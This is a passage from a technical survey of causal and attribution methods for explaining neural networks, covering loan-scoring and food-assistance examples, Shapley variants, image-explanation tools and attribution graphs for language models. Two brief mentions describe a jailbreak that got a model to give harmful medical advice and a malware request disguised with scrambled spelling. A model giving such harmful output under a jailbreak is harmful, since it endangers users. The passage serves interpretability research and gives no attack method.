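If we instead set negative cashflow to 0, unsecured exposure changes from its actual value of 0 to (0 ∧ 1) ⊕ 1 = 1, which keeps the score above the 0.5 threshold. If we also hold unsecured exposure at 0, the score drops below the threshold. Negative cashflow is therefore an actual cause too, but only with unsecured exposure as its contingency.

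No change to income, exposure or the guarantor brings the score below 0.5, whatever we hold fixed. Every larger set either contains one of the two causes or also fails to bring the score below 0.5, so there are no other causes. The only minimal sufficient set for this applicant is {X2, X3}. Strobel and colleagues consider the list of causes more informative because it shows that either feature could have changed the decision on its own.

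Another applicant has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither a high income nor negative cashflow. The bank again predicts high risk. With the causal model, the lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because raising income also changes expenses and cashflow. The other cause is the pair of high expenses and unsecured exposure, with cashflow held fixed. If we treat the five features as independent, no single feature is a cause, and the causes are three pairs: income and expenses, income and exposure, and expenses and exposure.

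### Searching for every cause

Checking the definition by brute force means testing up to 3^n combinations for n variables, because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, be held at its actual value, or follow its equation. For 28 variables, that is about 23 trillion combinations.

Strobel and colleagues reduce the work with branch and bound, a technique that neural network verifiers also use. They try candidate causes in order of size and skip any set that contains a cause they have already found, which guarantees AC3. For each remaining candidate, the algorithm takes these steps:

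1. Leave the role of every other variable undecided, and give each one a range that covers both its actual value and the value from its equation.
2. Pass these ranges through the causal equations and then through the network, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the score.
3. If the lower bound is at or above the threshold, discard all these contingencies at once. If the upper bound is below it, accept the candidate as a cause.
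4. If the bounds settle neither question, take the undecided variable with the widest range, consider its two roles separately, and repeat.

Passing a range through a logical equation requires arithmetic that agrees with the logic at 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a exclusive-or b" becomes a + b − 2ab. For the guarantor in the loan example, the first bounds on the score are 0.35 and 0.83, which lie on either side of 0.5 and so don't show whether having no guarantor is a cause. Splitting on unsecured exposure gives two cases, and the score stays at or above 0.5 in both, so it isn't a cause. The search continues after accepting a candidate so that it can also report the smallest contingency.

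In tests on random causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds, the branch-and-bound algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at 28. It timed out on a third of the runs with 30 variables and all of those with 34. With 20 variables, it took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 for brute force. Brute force never finished with 22 or more. The size of the network mattered much less, and going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time on models with 10 variables.

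A complete list of causes can be hard to use. The 115 completed runs produced 10,885 causes, and about 40% of these contained more than eight variables. In 18% of the runs there was no cause, because no setting of the variables moved the output by more than the test's threshold of 0.3.

### Reviews of food assistance

Strobel and colleagues tested the same algorithm once on real records, from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials re-investigate a sample of households to find errors in earlier benefit decisions. The researchers trained a network on these records to predict which households' decisions contained errors, then used the algorithm to explain why the network flagged the households it did.

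The causal model has 20 yes-or-no variables. Ten are basic facts, such as whether the household includes an elderly member. The other ten follow from these under federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two basic facts is true. Many real households share a profile, so the flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles to explain.

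| | With the causal model | Inputs treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of causes per profile | 23 | 50 |
| Range | 18 to 96 | 18 to 475 |

Ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes. Across all 11 profiles, it produced 1,118 causes, of which 14.9% were spurious. Strobel and colleagues call a cause spurious if the household stays flagged once the ten derived variables follow their rules.

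This test is stricter than AC2, which lets us hold every other variable at its actual value and so reproduce exactly the change made in the independent version. Every cause found under independence therefore also meets AC2 in the causal model, although it may not be minimal. The 14.9% measures how often a proposed change would fail in a household whose other entries respond to it, so it is the relevant figure for someone who wants to act on the explanation.

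For the same reason, the causal model allows some impossible households. A contingency can hold "has an elderly or disabled member" at yes while both facts that define it change to no. A cause can also be a derived variable such as "eligible", which no caseworker can change directly.

The case study is small, and its rules leave out deductions, state waivers and special households. The network was also a weak predictor. Given one household with an error and one without, it would score the one with the error higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weak accuracy doesn't affect whether the causes of its output are correct, but a different network could produce a different share of spurious ones.

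### Average causal effect

Actual causes explain one decision. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use causal models to measure an input's effect over the whole range of data. They treat the network itself as a structural causal model with one equation per neuron, and then substitute the equations into each other until only inputs and outputs remain. The score for setting input x_i to the value a is

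ACE = E[y | do(x_i = a)] − baseline,

where do(x_i = a) marks an intervention and E is the average over the other inputs. The baseline is the same average taken over all the values that x_i could have. For a yes-or-no input, the usual definition simply compares setting it to 1 with setting it to 0. In the two-input network, suppose x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output averages 1 if we set x1 to 1 and 0.5 if we set it to 0, so the average causal effect of x1 is 0.5, and so is that of x2.

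Running the network on the whole dataset for every value of every input would take too long. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the average from the output at the mean input, plus a correction based on the network's curvature and the covariances of the inputs. On a digit classifier, a faster version of this calculation took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04. The approximation assumes a smooth network, but a ReLU network has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the correction vanishes. For example, with x1 at 0.6, the two-input network outputs 0.6 or 1 depending on x2, and its average output is 0.8, but the approximation gives 1.

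They object to integrated gradients because its score for one input depends on the values of the others. For the product a · b with a baseline of (2, 2), a = 3 scores about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. The average causal effect of a = 3 is the same in both cases. This consistency is useful for describing the network in general, but it is a drawback when explaining one output, since changing a moves the product further when b is 100.

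The main test used a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. Only the first three values in each sequence determined the correct label. Integrated gradients gave all three positive scores, while the average causal effect gave the third a score of 0. Replacing the third value with random noise changed none of a million predictions, so the network had learned to ignore it. But the average causal effect seems to rank the other two in the wrong order. It gave the first value 0.48 and the second 0.72, although replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9.

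The method assumes that no input causes another, although the inputs may share a hidden common cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images by arguing that someone can paint over one part of a picture without altering the pixels next to it. For recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs, they rerun the network after each intervention so that later inputs reflect the change. The loan features violate the assumption because expenses affect cashflow, so the method can't trace the effect that expenses have through cashflow.

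### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build dependencies between features into a score. They keep Shapley's formula and change the value of each set of features to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

We set the features in S to their actual values and let the others change according to the causal model. Conditional replacement also lets the other features change, but it ignores the direction of cause and effect. In the earlier table of four people, it gave half the credit to "grandparent" in a model that reads only age. Making someone a grandparent doesn't change their age, so the causal version gives "grandparent" a score of 0.

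The causal version can still credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs the temperature x2, which the season x1 affects. Measured as differences from their averages, x1 is 2 and x2 is 3, and the expected temperature for a season of 2 is 2. The expected output v is then 0 with no features fixed, 2 with the season fixed, 3 with the temperature fixed and 3 with both fixed. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 for the season and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 for the temperature.

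Each score also splits into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change from setting the feature to its own value while the other features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect, which accounts for the season's entire score in this example, is the further change as the other features' distribution shifts in response.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both about 13 degrees Celsius. Unconditional Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, based mostly on temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave weight to the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues find this explanation more natural, but they didn't test it on users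 and acknowledge that such a test is needed.

### Responsibility and ReX

Another way to get a score from actual causes is to count how much else has to change. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, defines the responsibility of an input as

1 / (1 + |Γ|),

where Γ is the smallest set of other inputs that we must change before changing this one alters the output. This follows an older form of the definition, in which the contingency can take new values and need not stay at its actual ones. In Bertossi's example, a classifier with four inputs outputs 0. Changing x1 alone alters the output, so its responsibility is 1. Changing x2 works only after two other changes, which gives it 1/3. In the two-input network, changing x1 works once x2 is 0, so each input has a responsibility of 1/2.

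ReX, a tool for image classifiers, defines responsibility by sufficiency instead. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gives the original label when a fixed value replaces all the others. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. In the two-input network, each input is enough alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. ReX scores redundant inputs higher than jointly needed ones, while Bertossi's definition does the reverse. For the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1), Bertossi's definition gives each input 1 and ReX's gives each 1/2.

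Finding the exact values would mean testing every subset of pixels, so ReX approximates them:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier with each combination of rectangles visible.
2. Give higher responsibility to rectangles that belong to small combinations with the original label.
3. Divide those rectangles again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
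4. Stop when the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat the process from 20 random divisions and average the results.
6. Add pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

This method needs no access to the network's internals and takes about six seconds per image. Chockler and colleagues compared it with eight other tools by applying the last step to each tool's ranking. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to recover the label.

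| Ranking | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX had the smallest sets throughout, but it was designed to minimise set size. LIME did better on the vision transformer when the measure was how quickly the classifier's confidence rose as pixels were added. A more independent test used photographs with black patches that didn't affect the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels that ReX selected lay outside the patches, compared with 85 to 92% for the other tools.

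ReX treats pixels as causally independent. Chockler and colleagues argue that this is accurate as well as convenient, because covering part of an image disrupts correlations but leaves the other pixels unchanged. That is a good reason to leave out causal links between pixels, but it doesn't make the covered images realistic. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake note in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) that virtually all of them are off-distribution.

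Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 image models. The average set ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNext model to 25% for an Inception model, and on every model the sets were larger for misclassified images. They suggest that the size of a set may indicate how well a model handles masked images. If so, a small set doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses only a small part of an ordinary photograph.

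### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define three kinds of pixel set. In each case, the set must be minimal:

- A **sufficient** explanation keeps the label when we mask all the other pixels.
- A **necessary** explanation changes the label when we mask it and leave the rest of the image visible.
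- A **complete** explanation does both.

In the two-input network, {x1} and {x2} are each a sufficient explanation, and {x1, x2} is the only necessary explanation and the only complete one. When the inputs are independent and masking is the only allowed change, a necessary explanation is the same as an actual cause.

They also account for the classifier's confidence. A 1-complete explanation is a complete one that gives the same confidence as the original image, and adjustment pixels are the extra pixels needed to reach that confidence. The classifier labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set kept the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence of 0.6 required 82% of the image.

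On average, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image and its 1-complete sets about 53%. A small set of highlighted pixels may therefore be enough to produce the label but leave out much of what determined the classifier's confidence.

ReX checks whether a set of pixels is sufficient by masking all the others, but the set can stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. In one example, a small set of pixels gave the label "ladybug", and revealing a few more changed the label to a young newt. Kelly and Chockler prove that if a set must be sufficient for every setting of the other inputs, their definition becomes the same as that of an abductive explanation.

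### When the causal model is wrong

When features affect each other, someone has to supply the causal model. Strobel and colleagues assume this model is given and correct, so they prove only that the search finds every cause according to that model.

A small change to the loan equations shows what is at stake. The first applicant had no unsecured exposure, although negative cashflow without a guarantor normally leads to it. The published equation handles this exception with a flip, which is why improving the applicant's cashflow created exposure. Suppose the background factor is instead something that prevents exposure, such as collateral:

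X4 = X2 ∧ ¬X5 ∧ ¬U4.

With U4 = 1, this equation fits the applicant's record as well as the previous one. But exposure now stays at 0 when cashflow improves, so the score falls below 0.5 and negative cashflow is a cause without any contingency.

More data may not settle the matter. Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures that produce the same distribution of two features. For the model that outputs the temperature, with the values used above, the causal Shapley values are:

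| Structure | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0 | 3 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 3 |
| Each affects the other | 1 | 2 |

Heskes and colleagues call it "hardly realistic" to expect a complete causal model in practice. Their method needs only a partial order, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether the features within each group share a hidden cause or affect one another. However, the table shows that the judgement about hidden causes can change the scores.

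Some methods are also more sensitive than others to mistakes in the assumed causal order. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs, x1 and x2, is 1. Each input scores 1/4 when the output is 1. If we assume that x1 comes before x2, although neither affects the other, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2. The ordinary causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

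The objection applies most to equations that people have guessed and least to dependencies that are definitions, as most in the SNAP model are. Treating the inputs as independent doesn't avoid the objection, because independence is also a causal model, and probably a wrong one for income and expenses. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with each plausible model and rely mainly on the causes that appear with all of them.

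### Causes of the output and causes in the world

We need a causal model of the features for some questions but not others. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but we can change one entry without changing the person or the other entries, however strongly the true features depend on each other. To explain the algorithm, then, the only causal fact we need is that its inputs cause its output. We should therefore replace a removed feature with unconditional draws, and Janzing and colleagues regard attempts to improve SHAP with conditional draws as a mistake.

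Heskes and colleagues reply that such scores capture only direct effects and so miss root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through other features. Both positions are sound because they concern different interventions. Someone looking for a bug in the bank's network wants to know whether the expenses entry changed the score, and can find out by editing that entry. An applicant wants to know whether spending less would have changed the score, which also depends on how it would have affected their cashflow.

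Neither answer shows whether spending less would have made the applicant less likely to default. That would require a causal model that includes default itself, which the network doesn't contain. As Janzing and colleagues point out, a network can predict an outcome from its effects. If it diagnoses an infection from a fever, the fever is a cause of the diagnosis but not of the infection, and lowering the fever with a drug could change the network's output without curing the patient. Similarly, the causes found in the SNAP study explain why a network flagged a household, not why a caseworker made a mistake. The network predicts those mistakes only slightly better than chance, so it provides little evidence about their causes.

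## Following an input's effect through the hidden layers

A causal model of the inputs treats the network as a single step from inputs to output. But the network is a chain of equations, and we know them, whereas we have to guess the equations that relate inputs such as income and expenses. We can read any hidden value, replace it and run the rest of the network again. This can show how an input affected the output as well as how much.

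A network with one input shows what the extra detail is worth:

h1 = ReLU(3x), h2 = ReLU(2x), y = h1 − h2.

At x = 1, h1 is 3, h2 is 2 and y is 1. With a baseline of 0, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give x a score of 1, as they would for a network that simply copies its input. Here, though, the score is the sum of two effects, +3 through h1 and −2 through h2. Setting h2 to 0 raises the output to 3, and setting h1 to 0 lowers it to −2. An input with a score near zero may also have two strong effects that almost cancel.

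### Replacing a hidden value

Activation patching measures how much the output changes when we replace a single hidden value. We run the network on two inputs, then rerun it on the first with one hidden value replaced by its value from the second run. In the network above, with x = 1 as the first input and x = 0 as the second, patching h1 changes the output by −3 and patching h2 changes it by +2.

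The test is most informative when the two inputs differ in only one respect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures the model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is". If copying a hidden value from the singular run into the plural run lowers this difference, that value carries information about whether the subject is plural.

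Patching takes one run per hidden value, which is too slow for a full search. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward layers for every token. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

effect of replacing h with h′ ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂y/∂h,

where the slope comes from the first run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in h, but it can fail when a later unit has levelled off, just as gradient times input does.

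The two-input network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows where that failure occurs. Its hidden unit is 0 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0). Patching the value from (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the formula correctly gives (1 − 0) × (−1) = −1. But at (1, 1) the hidden unit's slope with respect to each input is 0, so the same formula applied to the inputs gives 0. The gradient therefore loses the effect between the inputs and the hidden unit. If the second run is (0, 1) instead, the hidden unit is 0 in both runs and patching it does nothing, because the inputs are redundant.

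### Building an attribution graph

Knowing that a hidden value matters is of little use without knowing what it represents. In an early response to this problem, Harradon and colleagues (2018) extracted concepts from image networks by training autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) on their activations. They then intervened on these concepts and fitted a causal model to the results.

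Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply a related idea to language models. Most of a language model's neurons are in its feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. These process each token's position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, so the method replaces them with units that are easier to interpret. It has six steps:

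1. Train a transcoder for the MLP layers. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using many more units but keeping only a few of them active at a time. Each unit is called a hidden feature.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns at the values they take there. Do the same with the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size.
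3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layer's, add the difference back as an error term. The substitute model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw an edge from each active hidden feature, input token and error term to every later feature and output it affects.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Change some hidden features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

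The weight of the edge from source s to target t in step 4 is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) is its linear effect on the target. The freezing in step 2 makes this effect linear, because it leaves no nonlinear operation between one hidden feature and the next. Apart from constants, the edges into a feature therefore add up to the value it receives before its own activation function. If we treat h1 and h2 in the one-input network as hidden features, the edge from h1 to y is 3 × 1 = 3 and the edge from h2 to y is 2 × (−1) = −2.

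Pruning has to count indirect routes too. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge without its sign and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In the one-input network, the edges into y become 0.6 and 0.4. Ignoring the signs at this stage stops opposing paths from cancelling, so pruning doesn't discard both. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a setting that pruned less left 236.

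The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million hidden features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. Without error terms or frozen attention, a substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the prompts excluded the easiest predictions.

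Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a hidden feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. This shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. The result is easier to read but may hide steps the original model takes.

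In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that lets outside researchers build such graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Input scores might show that the answer depended on "Dallas" and "capital", but they couldn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

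In the attribution graph, the token "Dallas" activates hidden features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct edges to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

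Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. They chose and labeled the groups before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with another state's capital. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to answer with something other than a capital.

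Lindsey and colleagues then tried to change the intermediate step. A second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", produced a similar graph with features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damaging a model can change its answer in many ways, while the graph predicted this particular answer. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. Some swaps with places other than US states also worked, but the replacement features had to be activated more strongly.

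Arora and colleagues later found a similar chain in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of transcoder features. Because both the model and the units were different, the Texas step is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test how reliable the method is beyond one successful case, Ameisen and colleagues switched off hidden features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence computed from the graph. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 means that their rankings agree perfectly. The graph's influence scores also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone or the size of a feature's activation.

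One layer after a change, the substitute model and the original moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and kept the one with the largest effect on the output. The case studies are therefore better evidence for an effect's direction than for its strength.

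*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image in four steps. The model has one stream of activations for the text prompt and another for the image. Each graph traces what activated one hidden feature at one step, rather than what produced the whole image.

For 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, switched each one off in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The median Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. The predictions were better for strong influences than for weak ones, where two pairs of features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in actual effect. The test compares only the sizes of effects,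 so it doesn't check whether the graph correctly shows which features promote or suppress others. The 86 targets also came from the study's own case studies, which were not a random sample.

In the graphs, text features supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step but only 5.4% at the last, which suggested that suppressing them would have more effect early on. When the text features for "cat" were suppressed during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of images. Suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none.

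Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is more useful than a simpler way of choosing features. The model tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red, together with three text features chosen in different ways, and generated 240 images per method. A person judged the images without knowing which method had produced each one.

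| Hidden features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0% |
| Red and three features often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three features from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's advantage is that removing the features chosen from it did less damage. Even so, for a blue strawberry, suppressing these features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

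A graph can predict the effects of interventions fairly well without being informative. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Error terms are sometimes the reason a graph is uninformative. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. In DifFRACT, hidden features accounted for 84% of what activated a text feature but only 46% of what activated an image feature, for which error terms made up another 30%.

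### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a language model completes with "Sally". The likely mechanism is an induction head, an attention head that attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current word. A graph with frozen attention shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. It doesn't show the role of the first "Aunt", which explains why the head attended to "Sally".

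Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it left out the most important step, how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so a graph can pass them even when it leaves out this step. Input scores that follow changes in attention, such as those from AttnLRP or from removing words, may therefore identify tokens missing from the graph.

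Another problem is that a graph of active features leaves out inactive ones, even when their inactivity affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the features for being unable to answer are off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

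The two-input network has the same structure. At (1, 1) its hidden unit is inactive, so a graph of active units shows the output coming entirely from the constant 1. If we add the hidden unit, the value going into it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the edges show that each input lowers this value by 1. This shows how the inputs keep the output high, which the gradient does not show. But we have to know that an inactive unit is worth looking at to find this.

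### Tracing individual neurons

Transcoders take a lot of computing to train, and they leave errors that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on the original neurons too early. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which already mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

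They also changed how they scored the neurons. Like the gradient approximation to patching, their method, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's value between two runs by a slope. But it computes the slope with rules from relevance propagation, treating attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts as constants. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients they tested.

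To check a set of neurons, they replaced the activations of all the others with their averages and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained:

share preserved = [m(set kept) − m(none kept)] / [m(full model) − m(none kept)],

where m is the logit difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. This was about as good as using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into interpretable features much as transcoders do. The attention layers kept running in this test, so the 200 neurons don't perform the whole task alone.

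Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons. But they kept the neurons with the highest activations, while Arora and colleagues kept those with the highest attribution scores, so the two results don't directly conflict. A neuron can be highly active without affecting the output being explained. A fair comparison would select both kinds of unit in the same way.

The graph for the Dallas prompt contained 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, much like those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing the group for "state" did not. Adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

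Researchers who pick 23 neurons out of 257 by hand may see the pattern they hope to find. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For each neuron, the system computes which input tokens activated it and which output tokens it promoted or suppressed. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. A second model uses each description to predict the group's scores, and the system keeps the one that predicts them best.

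On the state-capital questions, the automatic descriptions predicted input patterns about as well as human ones (average scores of 0.774 versus 0.779) and output patterns better (0.812 versus 0.648). The comparison is biased toward the automatic descriptions, because the system chooses the best of several using the same score. ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that got Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. Researchers still choose the number of groups themselves.

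Whether neurons are good units for such graphs depends partly on how often they represent several concepts at once. A neuron that represents different concepts on different prompts may rarely represent two together, in which case it can have a clear role in the graph of a single prompt.

Neurons are therefore a sensible first choice for a new model, since they need no extra training and add no reconstruction error. They don't solve the problem of frozen attention, because RelP also treats attention patterns as constants.

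### Groups of channels in vision networks

In a convolutional image network, the natural hidden unit is a channel, the feature map produced by one filter. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of channels that act together across many images. Its method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to score how much each channel contributed to the top class score for each of 50,000 photographs. It then trains a sparse autoencoder to describe each photograph's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called modes.

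A channel's contribution measures how its response affects the label, which its activation alone doesn't show. A channel may respond strongly to a background edge that has no effect on the label, or its response may lower the label's score. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by removing channels. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two most relevant modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions were more reliable than modes based on activations at identifying the channels needed to recognise a class. The method also worked on a vision transformer,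 but removing channels was less effective there.

A mode can be traced back to the pixels. For a set of channels c, pixel i scores

x_i × Σ_c (∂y/∂h_c) × (∂h_c/∂x_i).

This is gradient times input, restricted to the paths through the chosen channels. In the one-input network, it gives 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 for the path through h1 and 1 × (−1) × 2 = −2 for the path through h2. An ordinary saliency map shows only their sum. For two modes strongly correlated with the class "violin", the maps highlighted recognisable features, such as shiny wood and hands, in photographs from different classes.

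The published modes use only channels whose total contribution to the class score is positive. In the one-input network, they would include h1 and leave out h2. They can therefore show which channels combined to raise a score, but not which lowered it.

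## Tracing a language model's answer or an agent's action to its sources

An attribution graph for a language model usually explains a single token. Users are more likely to ask about a whole sentence, such as why a model summarising ten news articles wrote that a company had lost its licence. The prompt may contain thousands of tokens, and a separate score for each would be slow to compute and hard to read. Explaining the actions of an agent, a model that calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, is harder still. An action may depend on a message from twenty steps earlier, through text the model wrote in between.

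### Scoring a whole statement

The input features are now usually sentences, documents or tool results, and the output score is the log-probability of a chosen statement. If the statement consists of tokens r_i to r_j of the reply, then

log p(statement) = Σ_t log p(r_t | context, question, r_1 … r_(t−1)), for t from i to j.

We keep the statement as it is, delete part of the context and compute the sum again. This takes one forward pass, because the model doesn't have to write anything new. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability by 2.3, the statement has become ten times less likely. For an agent, we use the text of the tool call instead of the statement.

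*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. Models that cite their sources are generally trained to provide corroborative attribution. The difference matters most when a model misreads a sentence in its context and writes something false. Nothing in the context supports the false statement, but a contributive method should still find the misread sentence.

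### ContextCite

ContextCite adapts LIME to generated text:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with probability one half, and compute the probability p of the original statement. Do this 32 times or more with new random deletions.
3. Convert each p to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than a probability does.
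4. Fit a linear function to these values, as LIME does, and use its weights as attribution scores. A penalty on the size of the weights (the LASSO) sets most of them to exactly zero.

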